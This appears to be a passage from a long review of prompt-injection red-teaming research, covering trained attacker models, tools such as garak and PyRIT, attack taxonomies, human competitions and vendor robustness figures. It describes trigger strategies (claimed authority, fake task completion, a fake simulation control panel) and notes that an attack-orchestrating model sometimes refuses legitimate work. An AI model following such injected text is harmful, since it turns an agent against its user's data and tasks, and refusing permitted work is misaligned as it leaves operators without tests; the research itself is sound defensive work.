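These tests make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation. But on the withheld attacks and datasets, GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so nearly half the attacks may still have worked on the hardest of them. Wallace and colleagues point out that grading errors and ambiguous tasks sometimes make a perfect score impossible, which would explain some of the failures.

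GPT-Red also wrote the attacks in the first three of these four tests. The attacks in the last test are independent of it, but they are a fixed list that people wrote for earlier models, so the perfect score measures only resistance to static attacks. None of the four tests uses a new attacker that adapts to GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red, but GPT-Red had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In the competition scenarios, it could adapt to GPT-5.6 only by querying it. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the test would be much more informative. The success rate of below 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can try repeatedly will break a larger share of scenarios. On the other hand, the test left out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, which should make real attacks harder.

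It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model does support the method, since defenders trained by self-play became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker. According to the PISmith paper by Yin and colleagues, OpenAI reports that the gain in robustness came with no measurable loss in general ability.

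### A sequence of harder targets

Outside researchers have since attacked GPT-5.6 with their own attacker. In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), Yin and colleagues used output access to Luna, Terra and Sol, three versions of the model listed here from least to most robust. PISmith and RL-Hammer both scored 0% when trained directly against Luna or Terra. Every trigger failed, so neither method had even rare successes to learn from.

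Yin and colleagues' solution is a curriculum, a series of increasingly robust targets. They use PISmith to train the attacker, again a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against each target in turn, starting each stage with the weights from the previous one. Before each stage, they check whether the attacker already succeeds occasionally against the next target. They trained it on the GitHub part of the AgentDyn benchmark and tested it on all 560 of the benchmark's cases.

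| Models used in training, in order | Tested on | ASR, one try | ASR, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker's success depended heavily on the choice of intermediate models. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 of its attempts against Terra. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for the next stage to work. The algorithm used in PISmith reached 87.5% against Luna with ten tries after a better start, so PISmith's earlier 0% did not show that Luna was very robust.

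The triggers changed over the course of training. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini wrote in capital letters and ordered the agent to abandon the user's task. The one trained on GPT-5-nano kept the task but presented the attacker's action as a compulsory first step and threatened consequences if the agent skipped it. After training on Luna and Terra, the threats had mostly gone, and the trigger calmly restated the user's request with the extra step included. The attacker had been instructed to sound urgent and authoritative, so it learned the calmer approach from the rewards.

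Such a trigger depends on knowing the user's request. Yin and colleagues give the attacker that request, so these results may overstate what someone could do by sending the same invitation to many people.

### Reusing the attacker on unfamiliar models

Yin and colleagues reused the attacker from the final Terra stage on six models it had not trained against. Its training tasks came from GitHub, so the daily life and shopping columns show how well it handled new tasks and new models together.

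| Target | One try, all tasks | Ten tries, all tasks | Ten tries, GitHub | Ten tries, daily life | Ten tries, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
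| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Much of the attacker's success against GPT-6-Luna came on the tasks most similar to the training tasks. Even so, AgentDyn's standard static attack scored 0% on five of the six models, so all five would have passed a conventional test.

The exception was the Qwen model protected by SecOPD, where the static attack succeeded 3.6% of the time. SecOPD is a fine-tuning defence designed to resist adaptive attacks, but an attacker that had never trained on it succeeded in 87.1% of cases within ten tries. There are no results for the same Qwen model without SecOPD, so the defence may have helped somewhat, but it does not make the model safe against this attacker.

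A reused attacker can also be trained further. Extra training against Muse-Spark-1.2, a model from Meta, raised the attacker's ten-try ASR on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained attacker then reached 73.9% on Muse-Spark-1.3, although Meta reports that the newer version resists injections better. A company that improves its model can thus still be vulnerable to an attacker trained against the previous version.

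### Whether this contradicts OpenAI

Luna and Terra, two models in the GPT-5.6 family, are still vulnerable. Researchers outside OpenAI showed this using an attacker far smaller than GPT-Red. The attackers also worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark they had not been trained on. There they succeeded within ten tries in 72.5% of cases against Luna and 29.9% against Terra, while the static attack scored 0% on both.

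OpenAI's figure of under 4% comes from different scenarios and possibly a different model, so these results do not refute it. OpenAI labels its results only "GPT-5.6". If that means Sol, the closest comparison is a small test in which Yin and colleagues used the Terra attacker on Sol without further training. It succeeded in 2.9% of single tries and within ten tries in 7.3% of cases. The single-try rate is similar to OpenAI's figure, but Yin and colleagues could not afford to train the attacker on Sol. Against Terra, training raised one attacker's success rate from 1.9% to 29.2% on the same training tasks, so training on Sol might raise the low rate there too.

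## Red-teaming tools and the variety of attacks they find

A developer who lacks the resources to train an attacker model can run a packaged red-teaming tool. Three of the best known, garak (Nvidia), PyRIT (Microsoft) and promptfoo, are open source and come with ready-made attacks, so a security team does not have to adapt code from research papers.

### The parts of a tool

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled their tool, garak, on Nmap, a program that explores a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. garak does much the same with prompts, using four main parts.

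| Part | garak's name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Probe | Supplies prompts that try to cause one kind of failure |
| Text transformation | Buff | Alters the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them or encoding them in base64 |
| Connection to the target | Generator | Passes each prompt to the model or application and returns the answer |
| Scorer | Detector | Decides whether the answer shows a failure |

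Garak's term "detector" is confusing because garak's detectors judge the target's answers, while an injection detector such as Prompt Guard screens the target's input. PyRIT's term, "scorer", is clearer.

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe the other two tools, PyRIT and promptfoo, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. All three work for Dreadnode, a security company with a competing product, although Dheekonda also helped to create PyRIT. In PyRIT, an operator writes code that combines an attack with "converters", which translate the prompt, encode it or wrap it in a role-play. PyRIT also handles images, audio and video, and its scorers can give a yes-or-no verdict, a rating or a category. promptfoo takes its tests from a configuration file, uses plugins to write attacks and grades the answers automatically.

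Most of garak's probes are static and run in a set order. Adding a buff doesn't make them adaptive, because it changes the wording without regard to the target's answers. Some probes are adaptive, including one that uses a language model to reply to the target's answers. That model was fine-tuned on conversations in which earlier targets had failed. The example Derczynski and colleagues give tries to provoke toxic language rather than inject instructions. garak can also create new strings with gradient methods such as GCG.

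PyRIT's adaptive attacks include TAP and Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and builds up to a harmful request over several turns. promptfoo's prepared test cases are static. Its plugins can generate new prompts, but these are adaptive only if the plugin uses the target's earlier answers to generate them.

### A detector test from configuration to report

garak can test any Python function that takes and returns text, so a developer who wants to know whether a detector protects her calendar assistant can test the two together.

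1. She writes a function that puts garak's text into a calendar entry and runs the detector on it. If the entry passes, the function asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the manager, then returns the assistant's reply and its tool calls. If the detector flags the entry, the function returns "blocked".
2. She selects the probes for prompt injection, including those that hide instructions in character encodings, and adds a buff that paraphrases them. She sets the attacker's goal to sending the birthday greeting.
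3. She chooses a scorer. Many of garak's scorers look for telltale words, such as "Developer Mode" in the answer to a well-known jailbreak. None of those words would appear in a birthday greeting, so she writes a scorer that looks for an email to the attacker's address.
4. garak sends the prompts, which can run into the thousands, and logs each one with the answer and the score.
5. garak writes a separate "hitlog" of the attacks that worked and a web page that lists the most successful probes first. The page can group them by published risk categories, such as the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications.

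If the hitlog is empty, none of these prompts made this version of the assistant send an email that the scorer could recognise. The detector may not be the reason, because the assistant might have ignored every injection without it. To find out, the developer can run the same prompts with the detector off, and count how often the function returned "blocked" with it on. She also needs to run ordinary calendar entries to check for false alarms.

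The scorer can also fail. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword scorers recognise only known problems, and that a fixed sequence of prompts makes an audit brittle. Running more of the same probes would not help much. If 1,000 independent prompts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of similar prompts is about 0.3%, but an attacker can write different ones. Nasr and colleagues' search often broke defended agents that AgentDojo's static template had never broken. A static run with no successful attacks is most useful as a check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability.

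### An agent that runs the attacks

Dheekonda and colleagues say that operators of these tools spend more time assembling attacks than studying the target. As an alternative, Dreadnode offers an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 text transformations, runs them and reports the results.

In May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues reported a test in which an agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. The operator gave the agent 68 goals and wrote no code. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and a related search called Graph of Attacks with Pruning, with four transformations and a version that left the prompt unchanged. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, totalling 7,727 attempts. The reported attack success rate was 85%.

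That figure seems to include many refusals. It matches the 573 "findings" among the 674 attacks, but the tool classed only 401 attacks as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes, and the other 253 as refusals. The number of findings rated medium or worse is 421, the same as the jailbreaks and partial successes combined. The other 152 findings, all of low severity, therefore appear to be answers that the tool also classed as refusals. Without them, the success rate is 62%, or 59% for full jailbreaks alone. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

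In any case, the test provides little evidence about prompt injection because the attacks were jailbreaks. They aimed to elicit harmful or biased content, such as ransomware and phishing emails, but the software automatically tagged them as prompt injection for compliance reports. Llama Scout, released in April 2025, was also far from the strongest model available when the paper came out.

An agent of this kind also depends on a model that will carry out attacks. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says the orchestrating model sometimes refuses legitimate work because it classifies the operator's goal as harmful. These refusals can leave a category of attack untested. Dreadnode has not formally compared the agent with human experts. The three hours covered only a small part of its catalogue, and Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment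 takes days.

Other red-teaming agents do target AI agents. The one in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) typically needed two to five rounds to find a working attack in simulated customer-management software. No strategy dominated its successful attacks, so a tool that used only one would have missed many of them.

### Larger collections of attacks

Developers also train models on the attacks their red-teaming finds, as OpenAI did with attacks from GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a more robust model, using the trained attackers PISmith and RL-Hammer.

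He and colleagues ran each method against undefended models on 560 cases from AgentDyn and kept every trigger that worked during training. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the cases and produced 7,132 working triggers, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then retrained the model on each method's triggers, either by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the injection, or by having it imitate its own correct behaviour on clean data.

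He and colleagues tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three attacks that had not contributed to the training data: TAP, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, and ChatInject, a static attack that imitates a model's chat formatting. The table gives the number of scenarios broken by the most successful attack. The last column is for their own method, PIPETTE.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's triggers | PISmith's triggers | PIPETTE's triggers |
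|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The rates would probably be lower on a random sample, because He and colleagues chose scenarios in which static attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B.

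The gap between 19 and 11 is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 39 points. If the two collections were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. This calculation treats the two sets of 40 results as independent. Because both models faced the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario might be more precise, but the totals alone aren't enough to do that. Neither calculation accounts for the chance that retraining on the same triggers would produce a somewhat different model.

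PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in both Llama set-ups, by one scenario in one and two in the other, and the better result in the remaining Qwen set-up, by one scenario. If each comparison were a coin toss, there would be a 31% chance of PISmith doing worse in at least three of the four. The Llama collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 triggers, so comparing them hardly tests whether size matters. The experiment does not establish that the larger collection made the model weaker, but PISmith's Qwen collection was two-thirds larger than RL-Hammer's and brought no clear benefit. That is reason enough to distrust the number of attacks as a measure of a red team's work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered.

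### Why different wording is not enough

He et al. suspect that both attackers found a few tricks that worked and reused them across cases. Both methods encourage variety, for example through PISmith's entropy bonus, but they measure variety in the text rather than in the tricks. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding triggers that shared few word sequences with each other, or whose embeddings were far apart. The attacker earned these rewards by changing capitalisation, rephrasing sentences and adding irrelevant text.

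Wording can be a poor guide to whether two attacks use the same trick. One calendar entry might claim that the schedule has already gone out and the greeting is next, while another gives a fake completion code and lists the greeting as a new job. They may share hardly any words, but both pretend that the user's task is finished. Two other triggers can look alike because they contain the same name, address and greeting, although one impersonates an administrator and the other poses as a step in sending the schedule. A model trained on a thousand versions of the fake completion may learn nothing about attacks that impersonate an administrator.

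PIPETTE therefore compares descriptions of how the triggers work. A language model reads each successful trigger and explains how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. PIPETTE converts each explanation into a vector x and learns a dictionary D of 32 recurring components, which are also vectors. To see whether D covers a new trigger, it looks for weights γ that minimise

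½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

The first term is small when the weighted components add up to nearly x, and the second keeps most of the weights at or near zero. A language model then reads descriptions of the components with the largest weights and grades how fully they explain the trigger, giving a score E from 0 for an unfamiliar technique to 1 for a familiar one. The attacker's extra reward is 1 − E if the trigger works and 0 if it fails, so strange text that has no effect earns no extra reward. PIPETTE updates the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier techniques, which stops the attacker from earning the reward repeatedly with one new trick.

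He and colleagues used the same score to check how well each collection covered the ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped rising early in training, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's triggers also produced the most robust model in all four set-ups. But PIPETTE had the largest collection, with 8,299 triggers on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the grader against human judgement and that narrow coverage may not be the only cause of the differences.

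The complete PIPETTE defence adds a retraining method with written reasoning much like RETA's. TAP and the evolutionary search broke at most 4 of the 40 scenarios on any of the three models He and colleagues tested with the complete defence. The defence did not greatly reduce utility on clean tasks. The attacks used a 4-billion-parameter model to write their triggers and had no information about the defence. A stronger or better-informed attacker might do considerably better.

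### AutoPI's map of techniques

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, argue that a robustness test needs to measure variety even if nobody trains on the results. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attack of class c. If C contains every class and a test covers only those in S, then

min over c in S of R_c ≥ min over c in C of R_c,

so the test makes the model look more robust than it is unless S includes the weakest class. An adaptive attacker can miss that class too. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, planting fake conversation turns.

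AutoPI is a search attacker that works through PIAtlas, a published taxonomy of injection techniques that Damianakis and Psounis also wrote. PIAtlas classifies triggers by how the attacker constructs them, regardless of their goal or where the attacker plants them. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

| What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The command and its priority | An order to override earlier instructions |
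| The apparent source | A line that looks like a system error message |
| How readable the text is | An instruction in another language |
| The reason to comply | A claim of authority |
| The situation | A request for a fictional script in which the assistant acts |
| The form of the answer | An instruction to refuse and then carry on anyway |

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed template. It then has a language model write one short trigger for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using the taxonomy's definition and the text that will surround the trigger. If these all fail, a judge explains why, and AutoPI writes three more versions of each trigger, keeping to the same sub-technique. The full search allows 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts, but normally stops at the first success. The attacking model is assumed to know the user's request, which favours the attacker.

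Damianakis and Psounis also tested a version that skips the taxonomy and just rewrites the template up to 600 times. The table compares both versions with other attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before it attacks. A technique counts as covered if it appears in at least one successful trigger. For the ASRs, each attacker had roughly the same computing budget, including any training, except that AutoDojo used about three times its share. The last column leaves out the workspace setting because AutoDojo does not support it.

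| Attacker | Techniques covered, of 34 | ASR, all settings | ASR without workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static template | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | – | 62.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| Yin and colleagues' curriculum-trained attacker | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoPI, full search | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, template only | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% |

The attacker with the highest ASR was therefore far from the most varied. More than 99% of the curriculum-trained attacker's successful triggers included a claim of authority. AutoPI's full search covered the most techniques but broke only about half as many scenarios. Rewriting a good template works quickly but stays close to the original, while the full search uses many attempts on techniques that fail. A tester who wants both high ASR and variety has to do both runs, which together broke 70.6% of the scenarios.

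AutoPI has an obvious advantage in coverage, because it writes triggers from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. They tried to correct for this by having Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successful triggers from the text alone, and by comparing equal numbers of triggers. With 98 triggers each, AutoPI's full search covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner covered 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22. They also compared the triggers' embeddings, which do not depend on the taxonomy. PIMiner roughly matched AutoPI under one embedding model and beat it under the other, but AutoPI led under both when they excluded the scenarios that the static template could break. AutoPI's triggers seem more varied than most, but the size of its lead depends on the measure.

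The results on Claude Haiku 5.5 are much less informative. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's attack success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but this is a difference of only one or two scenarios. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and the curriculum-trained attacker each broke 5. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could also attack, AutoPI broke 6 and AutoDojo broke 4. The static template alone had broken 4, so the rest of AutoPI's search added only 2.

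Damianakis and Psounis intend AutoPI's triggers as training data but have not yet trained a model on them. To test whether variety itself makes a model more robust, researchers would need to retrain the same model on equally large collections that cover different numbers of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study that kept the amount of training data fixed and found that models trained on a wider range of techniques resisted unfamiliar attacks better.

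## Human attackers and tests of deployed models

A competition is a simpler way to collect varied attacks, because hundreds of people bring their own ideas. Nasr and colleagues ran one alongside their automated attacks. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in 40 challenges built from AgentDojo scenarios with ten models and five defences. Competitors typed a trigger into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned immediately whether the attack had worked. The organisers replaced the models' names with pseudonyms and did not tell competitors about the defences.

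### Many people against one search

The competitors and the evolutionary search faced the same problem in 29 scenarios, each with its own combination of model and defence. At least one competitor succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries for each.

This comparison treats all the competitors as a single attacker. Hundreds of people could try a scenario, and it counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, while the search had only one run. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will succeed. The search would probably also have broken more scenarios if it had been restarted many times.

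Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, but only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. On this evidence, the search was about as good as a dedicated competitor. However, it had more information, because it received the detectors' confidence scores while competitors did not know that a detector might be there. Competitors also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, so an individual's total is a rough measure of skill.

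### Why a detector seemed to help the attackers

For each defence, the organisers ran the same user task and attacker's goal with the defence on and off. With Prompt Guard 2 on, the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of submissions that succeeded, rose for five of the six models.

| Model | ASR without Prompt Guard | ASR with Prompt Guard | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% | +14.5 |
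| Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% | +7.4 |
| Command A Reasoning | 5.4% | 12.0% | +6.6 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash, with thinking | 4.7% | 7.8% | +3.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning | 0.6% | 1.0% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.1 |

Prompt Guard almost certainly did not make any given trigger more effective, because the detector either blocks a trigger or passes it to the model unchanged. So the two challenges must have attracted different submissions.

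The scoring gave people a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful trigger in each challenge earned $200. A competitor who first succeeds on her tenth submission has a success rate of 10%. If she then sends two shorter versions that also work, her rate rises to 3 out of 12, or 25%, although the agent is no easier to break. A few people shortening a working trigger could therefore produce a gap like the one for Gemini-2.5 Flash. Competitors may also have reused a trigger from one challenge in its twin, which had the same tasks, and one challenge may have attracted a larger number of skilled people than the other.

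The same thing happened with other defences. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, the attack success rate was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. To measure a defence's effect, the organisers would have to submit the same triggers with the defence on and off.

Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every challenge, but their tables list a 0.0% success rate against GPT-5 on a travel task, both with and without Protect AI's detector. If the figure is rounded, fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded. It could also reflect the competition's stricter rule, which required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's.

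### A competition for hidden attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition, which the AI security company Gray Swan hosted in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. There were 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through screenshots. OpenAI later used the competition's scenarios to test GPT-Red.

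An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks which of her emails are urgent, and a planted marketing email is meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Ordinary code checked for the harmful action in most scenarios, and a language model scored the reply.

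Competitors had more information than a real attacker usually would. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. They could try as often as they liked. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters around their models, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The results therefore describe the models without those filters, in conditions that favour the attacker.

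Competitors broke every model. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% on Kimi K2, 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main competition, and Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded more often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

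The requirement to hide the attack lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the attacker's criteria in just over half of those. Opus 4.5 took the action in about 2% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in only a quarter of those. AgentDojo's scoring, which does not take the reply into account, would have roughly doubled Gemini's ASR and quadrupled Opus's.

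Successes came at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, but this does not necessarily mean that the supply of new attacks was endless. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a working trigger with one word changed counted as another success. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so their habits must have affected the averages.

### Attacks that worked on other models

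Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks that broke the most robust models transferred best. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

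That may be right, but the scenarios could explain part of the pattern. Successful attacks on Opus 4.5 can come only from the minority of scenarios in which it failed, and any model may be easy to attack in those scenarios. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would separate the two explanations. Competitors could also reuse an attack from one model on another, so some of the attacks credited to Opus 4.5 may have first been used on a weaker model.

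Repeating an attack on the same model did not always work either. Even on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent, repeats succeeded only 50% of the time or somewhat more. A trigger that failed its single run on a new model might therefore have worked on a second run.

One unusually general attack told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel for issuing orders. With small changes of wording, this template succeeded 63 times across 21 scenarios and nine models. All 63 attacks came from the same person, and several models would have looked better if that person had not entered the competition. Dziemian and colleagues take the template's broad success as a sign that model families share weaknesses, and recommend limiting what an agent can do as well as training it further.

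### GPT-Red against the competitors

GPT-Red far outperformed the human competitors in these scenarios when attacking GPT-5.1. This seems to reverse the result of the earlier competition, but the two studies count human successes differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a success for people if anyone broke it, while Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, which fall with every failed attempt by a beginner.

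The human competitors also had less time with GPT-5.1, which joined only for the competition's last wave and received fewer attempts than the other models. But GPT-Red could practise on a copy of GPT-5.1.

GPT-Red's lead therefore shows that it writes working attacks more reliably than the average entrant, but not that it would have found every kind of attack that 464 people found, a limit that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The number of scenarios that only people broke, and the number that only GPT-Red broke, would be better evidence of whether a developer still needs both.

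Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that training an attacker helps most on harder tasks. GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without attack training each attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft tasks. Both could choose which task to attack and use what they had learned from earlier ones. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but only GPT-Red continued to make progress after that.

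### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind tests Gemini mainly with automated attackers, because people could not keep up with new versions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes attacks that try to steal private data, such as a passport number, from the user's conversation with Gemini. The trigger is in an email or calendar entry, and the attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the data to the attacker or writes it where the attacker can read it.

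The attacker does not know the number or the rest of the conversation, so one trigger has to work in many conversations. Google's engineers prepared triggers on one set of invented conversations and tested them on another. They report the best trigger's attack success rate (ASR), the share of test conversations in which it stole the data.

They used three attacks:

- **TAP** sees only Gemini's output. Google's engineers found that a language model was bad at rating failed attempts, so they scored each output by how many edits separated it from the function call the attacker wanted.
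- **Actor-Critic** also receives the probability that the attack will succeed. One model writes triggers and another uses the probability to suggest improvements.
- **Beam Search** starts with a blunt request, adds random tokens, and keeps those that make the attacker's function call more probable.

Against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defence, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and a highly successful trigger cost less than ten dollars to make. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful triggers paired with safe responses. The training covered the email function but not the calendar function. The table compares the Flash versions of the two models, without the guardrails Google adds to its public products.

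| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 needed between 1,560 and 12,519 queries. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell by 47 percentage points from one model to the other, but much of that drop came from Beam Search, whose ASR fell by 85 points on average. The ASR of the two attacks that write ordinary sentences fell by an average of 29 points, and in the calendar scenario TAP remained almost as successful as before.

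Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in a static test, in which Google's engineers replayed triggers written for Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 prompts. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The engineers say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

In the calendar scenario, a warning protected Gemini better than the training did. Google's engineers added an instruction not to reveal private information after the retrieved text. With this warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, the warning forbids the disclosure these attackers wanted, so it might do nothing against an instruction to send a birthday greeting. It could also get in the way of a user who wants to share her details with someone she trusts.

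The 6.2% may also be too low. When the engineers compared adaptive attacks with triggers they had prepared on an undefended model, the adaptive attacks did worse in 8 of 24 cases. They suspect that some defences give the search poor guidance without removing the weakness, much like gradient masking.

### Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish reports called system cards with new models. Anthropic's system cards break down prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards are on. VentureBeat published some of the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and later published figures for Opus 4.8.

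| Model and setting | Attempts | ASR without safeguards | ASR with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The attacker against Opus 4.8 was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that adapts to its target. Opus 4.6 never failed in one setting but failed most of the time in another, so a result in one setting can reveal little about the other. A company that uses the model both to write code and to operate a desktop would need both figures. Opus 4.8 appears less resistant to attack in coding than its predecessor, but a stronger attacker or harder tasks could produce the same difference.

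Results for Opus 5, from summer 2026, are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on its browser agent worked in 129 scenarios. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in the same number of web environments, with professional red-teamers as the attackers. The Opus 5 result is impressive, but the headline overstates it. If attacks worked in 1% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find none about 27% of the time. It also matters whether the attackers could adapt to Opus 5 or only reused attacks developed against earlier models.

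On a broader benchmark, Opus 5's ASR was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that this benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. The attacks appear to be a fixed list, so even with 15 attempts the test does not measure how well an attacker could do by adapting to Opus 5's answers.

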